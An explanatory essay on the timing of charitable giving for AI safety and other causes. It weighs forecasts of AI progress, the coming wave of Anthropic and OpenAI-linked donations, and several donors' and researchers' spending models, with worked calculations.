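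In May 2026 Kaufman estimated a 55 per cent chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028. This was made up of 10 per cent for very bad futures, 10 per cent for very good ones and 35 per cent for strange ones that are neither, and he warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Two years earlier he had estimated only a 10 per cent chance of a comparable change by 2026.

On the assumptions used so far, these odds are high enough to justify giving early. Money invested at 5 per cent grows by about 10 per cent in two years, so a donor should give now if she sees more than a 9 per cent chance that it will lose its use in that time. Kaufman's two extreme futures have a combined probability of 20 per cent, which is above that threshold even if money stays fully useful in all the strange futures. But the couple's net worth rose by 18 per cent after inflation in the past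 year, despite their donations, and two more years like that would raise the threshold to 28 per cent. How high returns might go is part of the 2026 dispute over saving money for the intelligence explosion.

### Giving before other donors arrive

Kaufman's other reason for haste is that people who have made money from AI will soon give much more. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, set out the argument that December. Many employees of Anthropic held views close to effective altruism and owned shares that they might soon be able to sell. He imagined a donor with $200,000 whose preferred charity will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year:

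| | Charity's funding this year | Charity's funding next year |
|---|---|---|
| Donor gives half each year | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |
| Donor gives everything this year | $1.2 million | $10 million |

Moving $100,000 forward adds 9 per cent to this year's funding and takes only 1 per cent from next year's.

The percentages matter only if extra money does less good when a charity already has a lot. If each 1 per cent increase in funding does the same amount of good whatever the total, which economists call logarithmic returns, the donor gains nearly nine times as much as she loses by moving the money. If the good done grows roughly with the square root of funding, she gains about three times as much as she loses. If every dollar does equal good, moving the money makes no difference. The advantage would also vanish if a 1 per cent increase did nine times as much good next year, for example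 because researchers had much more capable systems to study.

With logarithmic returns, the good that a small gift does is inversely proportional to total funding. If M₀ is what other donors give today and Mₜ what they will give in t years, premise 5 becomes

Mₜ ÷ M₀ > (1 + r)ᵗ.

She should give now if other people's giving will grow faster than her investments, provided nothing else changes. Dickens (2020) had reached a similar result with simple models in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*. Giving later looked better when no other donors entered the field, and faster growth in other donors' spending favoured giving now.

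The donor can have reason to give now even if she is unsure that other people's giving will increase. Suppose it will either rise tenfold next year or stay the same. With logarithmic returns and 5 per cent interest, she should give now if the chance of the increase is above about 5 per cent, because she loses only a year's interest if it doesn't happen. If she could learn enough in a year to do 20 per cent more good per dollar, the chance would have to be above 23 per cent.

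Early gifts can also help organisations prepare for later ones. Kaufman knew from running a programme that growth takes time, so he thought some of the work he cares about would soon be short of capacity more than money. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, is preparing in this way. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, it secured investments this year to build a supply chain for many more phones, which cost about $15 each, so the argument applies to near-term aid as much as to AI safety.

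### How much money is coming

Kaufman warned that Anthropic could fail, that its employees might have to wait a long time to sell their shares, or that they might want to fund different things. The first two risks have become less likely. When he wrote, a prediction market's median forecast was that Anthropic would go public in June 2027, and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. It went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

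In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that all seven of Anthropic's founders would give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Each then had about $3.7 billion, which implies about $21 billion in total. At the flotation price their pledge was worth $112 billion. Anthropic is also putting 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund and matching its employees' gifts of shares.

HeadTopics' *Anthropic's IPO Reveals $156 Billion Philanthropic Plan Tied to Effective Altruism* puts the fund at about $80 billion, staff pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion. The pledge figure is consistent with the 550 million shares Anthropic reserved for matching. If 84 per cent of those shares match early employees' gifts at three to one and the rest match gifts at one to one, staff have pledged about 242 million shares, worth $23 billion at the first trading price of $95.

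The other large source is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's first tax filing since OpenAI restructured.

| Source | Estimated value | State of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | Voluntary pledges that they can revoke |
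| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | No detailed spending plan yet |
| Anthropic staff and company match | $76 billion | Many staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $41 million in grants in 2025 |

These values are uncertain. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report, notes that Anthropic's shares fell below the flotation price within days, leaving the company worth just over $1 trillion. OpenAI's value has risen, but Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company has delayed its own flotation, so the foundation will have to wait longer to sell its stake on a public market.

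Charities have received very little of this money so far. The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about 0.02 per cent of its assets. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), the foundation has approved $1 billion of grants in the past eight months, only 0.6 per cent of its assets at the end of 2025, and has paid out several hundred million. A donor who, like Shulman, considers the whole group's spending rate therefore has more reason to give now.

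Kaufman's third worry remains. Anthropic plans to continue much of its AI safety research inside the company, and *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that its fund is meant for other kinds of giving, possibly including help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The OpenAI Foundation, however, lists "AI Resilience" among its three priority programmes. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have promised at least 10 per cent of their income through Giving What We Can, but nobody knows which causes the rest of the company's 5,300 employees will choose.

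KSL cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Adding a little over 3 per cent of that to the $136 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2024 would increase the total tenfold, as in Kaufman's example. His one-year timetable was too short, since most of the staff's shares are still locked up, but he made his own extra gifts before the new donors' money came. Donors who accept his argument still have some months before the new donors can sell.

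The argument is weaker for gifts to political campaigns, which Kaufman and Wise have also made. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reports that Anthropic has ruled out political donations from its fund and that American law forbids them for the OpenAI Foundation. The two largest institutions will therefore not fund campaigns, although individual employees could. Whatever other donors do, gifts to a campaign still need to arrive before the election.

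### MIRI's forecast of 2015

AI safety organisations have used this argument before. In *Why Now Matters* (July 2015), MIRI predicted that AI safety research would be much easier to fund in five years, because large funders and perhaps governments would enter the field. MIRI wrote that it would "very likely take $10M today over $20M in five years". At 5 per cent interest, $10 million would grow to only $12.8 million in that time. A donor who agreed with MIRI should have waited only if she could earn more than about 15 per cent a year.

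MIRI's second reason for growing early was that it could influence the direction of a young field. Musk, Bostrom and others had drawn attention to AI, but there was little agreement about what researchers should do. If MIRI waited until 2018 to expand, the new interest might already have gone into short-term problems such as making driverless cars safer.

The forecast about money was right. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI the next year, and by August 2021 a reader of one of Dickens's essays wrote that AI safety was short of people much more than money. This supports Kaufman's view that a field can move from too little money to too little capacity within a few years. But it doesn't show that $10 million in 2015 would have achieved more than $20 million in 2020. That also depends on whether MIRI would have used its early influence well. MIRI was asking for donations at the time,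 so its judgement on that point deserves less weight than its forecast.

Expected funding can also disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's main financial backers until his cryptocurrency business collapsed, and he later went to prison for fraud. An organisation that had hired staff expecting his grants would have had to find another funder or shrink. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A gift that helps a charity grow is therefore riskier for a donor than one that pays for a project the charity can finish.

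### Dickens's rule

Dickens made his money at a technology start-up and put much of it into a donor-advised fund, which may hold most of what he will ever give. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), he assumes that the fund will be worthless once a singularity comes. The effects of early gifts can compound, but later gifts can draw on better information. Since he doesn't know which matters more, he would like to give the same amount every year until the singularity.

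If he knew that it was five years away, he would give 20 per cent of the fund each year, and if it was ten years away, 10 per cent. To allow for uncertainty, he divides the fund among the possible dates in proportion to their probabilities, and spends each part evenly up to its date. If P(t) is the probability that the singularity comes in exactly t years, the share of the original fund that he gives in year T is

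P(T) ÷ T + P(T + 1) ÷ (T + 1) + P(T + 2) ÷ (T + 2) + …

To set each year's giving, he divides the probability of each date that has not yet passed by the number of years from the start until that date, and adds up the results. If the singularity is equally likely to come after five or ten years, he gives 0.5 ÷ 5 + 0.5 ÷ 10 = 15 per cent of the original fund a year for the first five years. Only the second term remains after that, so he gives 5 per cent a year for the next five. If the singularity comes after five years, a quarter of the fund is wasted.

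Dickens also tried two smoother distributions with a median of seven years. One was log-normal, in which half the median is as likely as double. The other was a Pareto distribution with a minimum of three years, which gives more weight to very distant dates. With either, he would give about 20 per cent of the fund in the first year and less each year afterwards, though the Pareto schedule starts higher and falls faster. The first gift exceeds one-seventh of the fund because near dates affect the average more than distant ones. For example, the rate would be 33 per cent a year for a date three years away and 9 per cent for one 11 years away, which average 21 per cent.

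The rule is a sensible compromise, but Dickens doesn't derive it from a goal such as doing the most expected good. If each year's gift has logarithmic returns and only gifts made before the singularity count, a donor does the most expected good by giving each year in proportion to the chance that the singularity hasn't happened yet. The first gift is then the fund divided by the expected number of years before the singularity. The next table compares the two schedules for pairs of equally likely dates.

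| Possible dates | Dickens's rule | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 years | 15% a year, then 5% | 13.3% a year, then 6.7% |
| 2 or 13 years | 28.8% a year, then 3.8% | 13.3% a year, then 6.7% |

Both pairs average 7.5 years. Greater uncertainty makes Dickens give much more at first, while a donor with logarithmic returns makes the same first gift. If the singularity came after two years, Dickens would have 42 per cent of his fund left and the other donor 73 per cent. If it took 13 years, Dickens would have spent 11 of them giving very little. A donor's preference between the schedules depends on whether she worries more about dying with money unspent or about running short when it matters.

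Dickens advises against following the schedule blindly. He would recalculate before each gift to account for new evidence, including the fact that the singularity has not yet arrived. But the rule has a flaw, because recalculating can change the schedule even when the donor has learned nothing. In the example with five or ten years, a donor who recalculates every January learns nothing until the fifth year is over, yet her yearly gifts rise from 15 per cent to 21 per cent of the original fund. By the end of the fifth year she has spent 85 per cent of it instead of 75. The schedule based on logarithmic returns changes only when she learns something.

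The model also leaves out investment returns and the possibility of a slow takeoff, in which money might stay useful for years after AI begins to transform the world. Dickens considered including them but doubted they were worth the added complexity. He usually assumes a return of 5 per cent, which would hardly change his answer. One reader objected that funds invested in AI had earned far more, and Dickens replied that past gains are a poor guide to future ones.

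Another reader, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he gives sooner because he expects other people's donations to increase. This is Kaufman's argument, and it conflicts with Dickens's wish to give equal amounts. If Dickens supports a charity that will have ten times as much money in two years, the same gift will do much less good then. But he could still give evenly over time by moving to causes that the new donors neglect.

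### Earlier models of spending on AI safety

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, reached much lower spending rates five years earlier. The model treats all donors to AI safety as a single fund that decides once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and nobody knows in advance how much research is needed to make it friendly. If the fund has paid for enough research by that date, it can spend whatever money is left; otherwise everyone dies.

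The best spending rate depended on the median estimate of when AGI would arrive. If the median was around 2050, as surveys suggested at the time, donors should spend at most about 3 per cent of their capital a year. If it was 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 per cent a year. Even if it was a decade away, they should spend only 5 per cent a year at first, then 1 to 2 per cent if AGI had not arrived.

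The difference from his later figure of 20 per cent comes partly from whether money keeps its value after AGI. In the 2021 model it does, so donors hold some back even when AGI is near. William Kiely objected that altruists should instead maximise the chance of survival, since a safe AGI would make the future so valuable that their remaining capital would hardly matter. Dickens replied that an earlier draft had used that goal and had recommended spending a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. He had changed the assumption to check that short timelines would still favour faster spending when money had another use.

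The 2021 model also assumed that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, which Kaufman's experience contradicts. If organisations need years to grow, donors have to begin earlier. When a reader asked about this, Dickens tried treating labour as the scarce resource. With a 20 per cent yearly return on recruiting and training, and a median date of 2050, everyone would build capacity until 2050 and only then turn to research. He was not sure he had modelled this correctly, but the result suggests that money spent early might do the most good by training people, even if direct research can wait.

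Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool that calculates the best spending schedule from a user's assumptions. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. The recommended rate varies widely because it depends on timelines and several other inputs. They estimated that the actual rate was at most 3 per cent.

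One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2 per cent yearly discount for dangers other than AI was far too high. Another found it very counterintuitive that spending peaks after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. The peak comes after that date because, for a while, the community's resources grow at a faster rate than the chance that AGI is still to come declines. A donor who expects AGI in a particular year may still prefer to be ready for that year, since spending that peaks afterwards will often be too late.

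The gains from better timing were fairly modest. Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedule was usually 5 to 15 per cent better than spending only the interest, and 15 to 50 per cent better than a simple projection of what the community would spend. Estimates of how much good different causes do can vary by factors of thousands. If these results are roughly right, a donor like Dickens has more to gain from choosing a recipient carefully than from adjusting his yearly rate, as long as he doesn't wait until the money is useless.

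## Forethought's comparison of early, middle and late arrival

Dickens divides his fund among the possible dates of a singularity according to how likely each one is. He doesn't ask whether a dollar would achieve more if the singularity came on one date rather than another. Many donors think it would, and they plan for the earliest plausible date because they believe few people are ready for it and an AI takeover would be most likely then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes this, though it is presented as a rough research note and warns of lower confidence in its methods and conclusions. It argues that funders who want to prevent a takeover should plan for about 2035, while people who can start work on the problem today should plan for an earlier date.

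### Three arrival dates

Mia and Will compare three dates by which AI could do all the research that produces better AI.

If that happens by the end of 2027, Forethought expects one of today's leading American laboratories to get there first, mostly through better software, and expects very fast progress afterwards. Governments would have done little to prepare. People who work on AI safety would be fairly rich from their investments in AI companies but wouldn't have time to spend most of the money well.

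By 2035, AI at today's level would have had almost a decade to spread through the economy. The United States would probably still lead, though other companies might have overtaken today's, and China would have a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, the two countries would be about equally likely to lead. Takeoff would probably be slower, so people might have a long time to prepare with the help of human-level AI. Donors would have had far longer to learn and save, but they might struggle to find good uses for their money if the field was crowded or the important work had moved to China.

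Some gifts are useful only for some of these arrival dates. Outreach to school pupils takes too long to matter by 2027, and so does supporting a candidate for minor office who may later hold a major one. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives early.

### Two ways to improve the outcome

Mia and Will separate the good that a person can do into two kinds:

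takeover impact = cut in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

trajectory impact = rise in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

Forethought measures value on a scale where 0 is a future after AI takeover and 1 is the best future people could achieve. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80 per cent and a future without takeover is worth 0.25 on average. A grant that cuts takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. A grant that makes a coup less likely, and so raises that average from 0.25 to 0.26, adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The second grant adds over three times as much, though raising the average by that amount may be much harder.

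For a grant that does both, the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, has a combined formula. If P is the chance of avoiding takeover, K is the value of the future without one, b marks their levels without the grant and x their levels with it, the gain is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

In the example, this is 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.0106.

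The good done by reducing takeover risk depends on both the size of the reduction and the value of the future, but the usual argument for planning early considers only the reduction. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk by 1.2 percentage points if AI arrives early (2027) and by one point if it arrives in the middle scenario (2035). If the future is worth 0.2 in the early scenario and 0.3 in the middle one, her impact is 0.012 × 0.2 = 0.0024 in the early scenario and 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 in the middle one, so she does more good in the middle scenario even though she removes less risk.

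### How much each future is worth

To estimate these values, Mia and Will assume that almost all of the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. They list four conditions for such a future and estimate the probability of each, given that people avoid takeover and meet the conditions listed above it. They ignore other obstacles, which they assume are the same at every date. Each cell gives Mia's estimate and then Will's.

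| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never control almost everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and can bargain over them | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
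| Value of the future (product of the four) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

The middle value is 1.29 times the early one for Mia and 1.54 times for Will, which they report as a future worth 30 to 50 per cent more. It is 1.93 and 1.58 times the late value, or 55 to 90 per cent more. The 90 per cent figure is probably a mistake, because Mia's four inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. With that correction, her middle future is worth about 75 per cent more than her late one.

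Will's figures are much lower than Mia's, mainly because he takes seriously the possibility that only people who already have some sympathy with utilitarianism have good enough values. This hardly matters when comparing dates, because the comparison depends only on the ratios between each person's own figures.

Mia and Will say that the danger of extreme concentration of power does most to lower the value of the early scenario. But in the row for that danger, they rate the middle future only 5 to 8 per cent better than the early one. In the rows for values and reflection, Mia rates it 14 and 10 per cent better, and Will rates it 22 and 21 per cent better. Concentration of power also affects those two rows, since a hundred rulers would pass the test for avoiding extreme concentration but might still all have bad values. But Mia calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and Will says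 he is particularly unsure about reflection.

### The assumption about China

Mia's estimate for concentration of power shows why she prefers the middle date. She gives China a 10, 30 or 50 per cent chance of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, in the early, middle and late scenarios. For the United States, her figures are 85, 55 and 35 per cent. She thinks a dominant China would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. For a dominant United States, she puts the risk of a coup at 22 per cent in the early scenario, 10 per cent in the middle one and 7 per cent in the late one, because a slower takeoff gives people more time to prevent it. The total risk in the early scenario is

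0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.237.

The same calculation gives 0.205 for the middle scenario and 0.275 for the late one. Most of the danger comes from an American coup if AI arrives early and from Chinese dominance if it arrives late.

This assumes both that China is more likely to lead later and that a Chinese lead would be much worse. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) supports the first claim. By 2035, he writes, China may have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls. But he says nobody knows what state the United States will be in by then, which makes it hard to rely on the risk of an American coup being low. Mia and Will both use the 50 per cent figure but give no evidence for it.

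If a dominant China were no more likely than a dominant United States to let a few people take control, and Mia's other estimates stayed the same, the late future would rise to about 0.20 and the middle one to 0.31, still well ahead. If her late estimates for values and reflection also matched her middle ones, the late future would be slightly better than the middle one. Will expects good values to be much less likely under Chinese dominance, and his values row accounts for most of the gap between his middle and late estimates. For reflection, he considers the possibility that state control of information would protect people from dangerously persuasive ideas, which would favour China.

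Before this exercise, Mia and Will expected later arrival to lead to better futures and hadn't appreciated how much Chinese influence could matter. They say that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have put the early scenario first. A donor should therefore give the formulas more weight than the ranking.

### Money and direct work

On these estimates, someone who wants to prevent a takeover should plan for 2027 only if she can cut the risk by at least 30 to 50 per cent more in that scenario than in the middle one. Mia and Will think that researchers and policymakers who already understand the problem may well meet this condition. If AI arrives in 2027, nobody will have time to train many more of them, governments will be slow to help, and the risk will probably be higher, so there is more of it to remove. (One consideration points the other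 way. Today's models learn from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to train to follow human values, and a later kind of AI might not have this advantage.)

Money is different because it has to buy someone else's work. If there are too few trained people, even a funder with tens of billions of dollars can't hire more of them by 2027. With eight more years, new organisations can grow and students can become researchers. If takeoff is slow, funders may also be able to hire any number of human-level AI researchers without having to find or train them.

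The funds would grow in the meantime. Mia and Will put the past growth of effective altruism's resources at 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight years at those rates would multiply them by between two and six. The upper rate excludes $16.5 billion that Bankman-Fried's company FTX was expected to provide, so it already accounts for the loss of that money. But governments and other donors will probably also be spending more by then, leaving fewer neglected opportunities. Mia and Will accept this but still favour dates close to 2035 for funders.

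Their argument is about very large sums, but it also matters to a donor with $10,000. If a charity can't find people to hire, a small gift helps it no more than a large one. As Kaufman argued, she may still be able to help before new money arrives. She could also plan for 2035 without holding the money until then, for example by paying for a doctoral student this year, with most of the benefit coming in the 2030s.

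For donors who would rather improve the future than prevent a takeover, Mia and Will tentatively recommend planning for 2045, because people are more likely to avoid takeover if AI arrives late. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 70 per cent in the early scenario and 90 per cent in the late one, the same improvement is worth 29 per cent more in the late one. But a donor would lose that advantage if she could achieve only three-quarters as much improvement in the late scenario. This might happen because people who work on AI safety now have close links to the leading companies and would have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. Mia and Will are unsure whether improving the future gets easier or harder with time.

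### Multiplying by the probability

Mia and Will don't account for how likely each scenario is, so a donor has to supply those probabilities herself. Suppose she can fund either people who test current models or a programme that trains researchers. In the next table, the figures for how much takeover risk each grant removes are invented, and the values of the future are close to Mia's. Impact is the risk removed multiplied by the value of the future.

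| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Risk removed by testing | 6 units | 2 units | 1 unit |
| Risk removed by training | 1 unit | 5 units | 4 units |
| Impact of testing | 1.26 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Impact of training | 0.21 | 1.35 | 0.64 |

The largest impact in the table is that of training in the middle scenario. But if the donor puts the chances of the three scenarios at 60, 30 and 10 per cent, testing has an expected impact of

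0.6 × 1.26 + 0.3 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.93,

compared with 0.60 for training. If she puts them at 20, 50 and 30 per cent, training wins by 0.91 to 0.57. If the middle and late scenarios keep those relative odds, she should choose testing when she thinks the early scenario is more than about 40 per cent likely.

### The case for planning early

One commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought most people should still focus on early dates, and gave full automation of AI research a 25 per cent chance within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. The commenter also thought work has more effect in the early case, because less will have changed, so people can aim it more precisely, and because concrete plans suffer less from wishful thinking. Work aimed at an early date would usually remain useful if AI came later, while work aimed at a late date often wouldn't help if AI came early.

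Mia and Will partly agree. They note that direct work for the early scenario also builds a group of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. But they reply that some of the work that would help in later scenarios takes years to pay off, so people can't put all of it off.

A calculation by tlevin in the newsletter Multiplier shows how much the assumption about leverage matters. It starts with rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then multiplies them by 3 for the years before 2029 and by a third for the years after 2036. These multipliers come loosely from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin admits they may be totally wrong. The last column is an invented alternative for a funder whose money does twice as much good between 2029 and 2036 as before or after.

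| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight with tlevin's multipliers | Weight for the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 10% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 24% | 34% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 19% | 28% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

Both columns use the same forecast, but one gives the years before 2029 more than four times as much weight as the other. tlevin was considering whether someone should take a master's degree before starting a policy job. That is a choice about direct work, so the high early weight is consistent with Forethought's advice. A donor would be mistaken to copy that weight without asking whether money has the same leverage as direct work.

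Ord worries that people who work on AI risk already bet too heavily on transformative AI arriving early. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time is one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. The same reasoning applies to a gift that starts a research field. Another commenter replied that people hedge poorly against early arrival, because most research on problems other than controlling AI assumes there will be time to use the results.

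### The early scenario since January

Evidence published in November makes full automation by the end of 2027 more plausible than it was when Mia and Will wrote. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网 reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI now causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's warning that AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the essential stages of training by itself.

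In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, a forecast based largely on METR's estimate. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This could happen before full automation, since people might still improve on the AI's work.

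Evidence from everyday work is more mixed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's agents can reliably complete has grown much more slowly than such forecasts predict.

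The case for directing money at the early scenario can weaken even as that scenario becomes more likely, because a donor has less time left to influence it. In January she had almost two years, and now she has about one. Most of the Anthropic staff's shares are still locked up, which fits Mia and Will's expectation of a rich safety community that runs out of time to spend its money. If the delay halves what the testing grant can achieve in the early scenario, from six units to three, the donor should choose the grant only if she thinks that scenario is more than about 62 per cent likely, up from 40 per cent.

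In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AI takes longer. For the donor in the example, this favours a testing group that can produce useful results within months and train new researchers if it has years.

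## The 2026 dispute over saving money for the intelligence explosion

In a Forethought note of January 2026, MacAskill and Mia Taylor advised funders who want to prevent an AI takeover to plan for about 2035. MacAskill went further that summer in a podcast conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson, arguing that large donors should invest now and spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. Forethought calls the conversation informal and based on early-stage research. By mid-August, Zvi Mowshowitz had called the idea "bonkers", and Manifund, a non-profit funding platform for charitable projects, had published a rebuttal.

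Both sides take seriously the possibility that a singularity is close. In 2020 MacAskill favoured waiting to give because he thought the present was probably not a special time. He still favours waiting, but now because he thinks a special time is coming and money will do more good once it starts.

### Spending during the explosion

Under Dickens's rule, a fund becomes worthless on the date of a singularity. MacAskill and Davidson think it is a mistake to treat AGI as such a hard deadline. An intelligence explosion could last for months or years, and while people still own property and make important decisions, a donor can keep buying things that affect the outcome. If her investments have grown 10 to 100 times by then, as they think plausible, she can buy far more.

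According to the January note, money can't quickly produce more trained people. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI that can fully replace human workers to remove this hiring bottleneck, since a donor could run thousands of copies of one good AI researcher. The donor could also choose which subjects advance fastest. Their suggestions include information security, defences against pandemics, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. They also suggest neglected subjects that require only reasoning, such as population ethics and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

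The plan works best for research that doesn't need physical experiments. A new vaccine still has to go through trials, and more AI biologists can't make the volunteers' immune systems respond faster. The donor would also have to compete for AI labour. During an intelligence explosion, an AI company can use the same chips to build its next model, and it may outbid any charity for them. If the price of an hour of AI work and the value of her shares both rise tenfold, she can afford no more hours than she could today, though each hour may achieve more.

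When thinking becomes cheap, anything that depends mostly on skilled mental work should also become cheap, while land, energy and factories may not. MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. They think the patent system would stop making sense, presumably because it rewards inventors with years of monopoly for work that AI could do at little cost. A donor who acted before governments did might pay for a new drug outright and let anyone manufacture it. She might also pay for good medical and financial advice for poor people, since MacAskill and Davidson worry that only a small elite might have superintelligent advisers. Such bargains would last only until the institutions caught up, so she would have to be ready for them.

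For this reason MacAskill doesn't recommend giving nothing now. He distinguishes between gifts a donor would have made anyway, investments that let her give more later, and spending now that prepares her to give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks this preparatory spending will often look best. For example, a foundation might have AI systems assess small grants this year and check their judgement to learn how far to trust them with large grants in 2030.

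Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5 per cent of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. For a donor with $10 billion, that would be $500 million in a little over three years. The draft seems to be unpublished, because in late November the newest article listed on Forethought's page *William MacAskill* was from June. The 5 per cent figure may therefore still change.

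MacAskill himself says the whole argument might fail if people can learn to give away large sums well only through a long series of real attempts. AI could read a thousand applications in an hour, but if a grant takes a year to show results, five rounds of trial and error still take five years. He and Davidson also discuss whether new money will crowd out the savers, whether a richer world will offer worse giving opportunities, and whether too much spending would attract grifters or distort a field. A donor's values may also drift during a long wait. One remedy they consider is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. That would protect the donor's original aims, but she could not correct them if she later learned they were mistaken.

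They consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that a large donor soon runs out of good opportunities. MacAskill estimates that those available now could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which limits someone with $10 billion but not someone with $10,000. Small donors may also earn lower returns on their investments. OscarD, a commenter on Dickens's post about donation timing, recommended two hedge funds that bet on AI, but noted that it is hard to invest in them without being very wealthy.

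### Whether investors can expect such returns

The idea of saving for a slow takeoff is at least seven years old. Milan Griffes argued in *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don’t give now* (2019) that if takeoff was slow and public companies led AI research, their shareholders would earn outsized returns. He concluded that an altruist should hold a basket of such shares, or perhaps an index fund, and give later, whether or not she counts future generations. He named the AI laboratories of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and IBM, set OpenAI aside because it was unclear who would receive its gains, and wrote before Anthropic existed. Even a donor who was right about AI could therefore have missed much of the gain by choosing the wrong companies.

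Two people who replied to Griffes anticipated the 2026 dispute. One pointed out that in a slow takeoff the economy might double over four years before it began to double every year. The donor would then have perhaps twice as much money but only a year or two to spend it on AI safety. The other thought that the neglect that made AI shares cheap would also make AI philanthropy unusually effective. A successful investor might end up with a larger share of the world economy but a much smaller share of the money spent on influencing AI.

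Dickens usually assumed that the shares would earn 5 per cent a year, but OscarD thought 50 to 100 per cent was reasonable for funds that bet on AI, judging by their record. The table shows what one dollar becomes at different rates of return. Waiting is better if the chance of the money staying useful is higher than the percentage in brackets, assuming leverage is otherwise unchanged.

| Yearly return | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
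|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.16 (86%) | $1.28 (78%) | $1.63 (61%) |
| 50% | $3.40 (30%) | $7.60 (13%) | $58 (2%) |
| 100% | $8 (13%) | $32 (3%) | $1,024 (0.1%) |

Even at OscarD's rates, savings would grow only three- to eightfold in three years. A donor would have to more than double her money every year to have ten times as much by the end of 2029.

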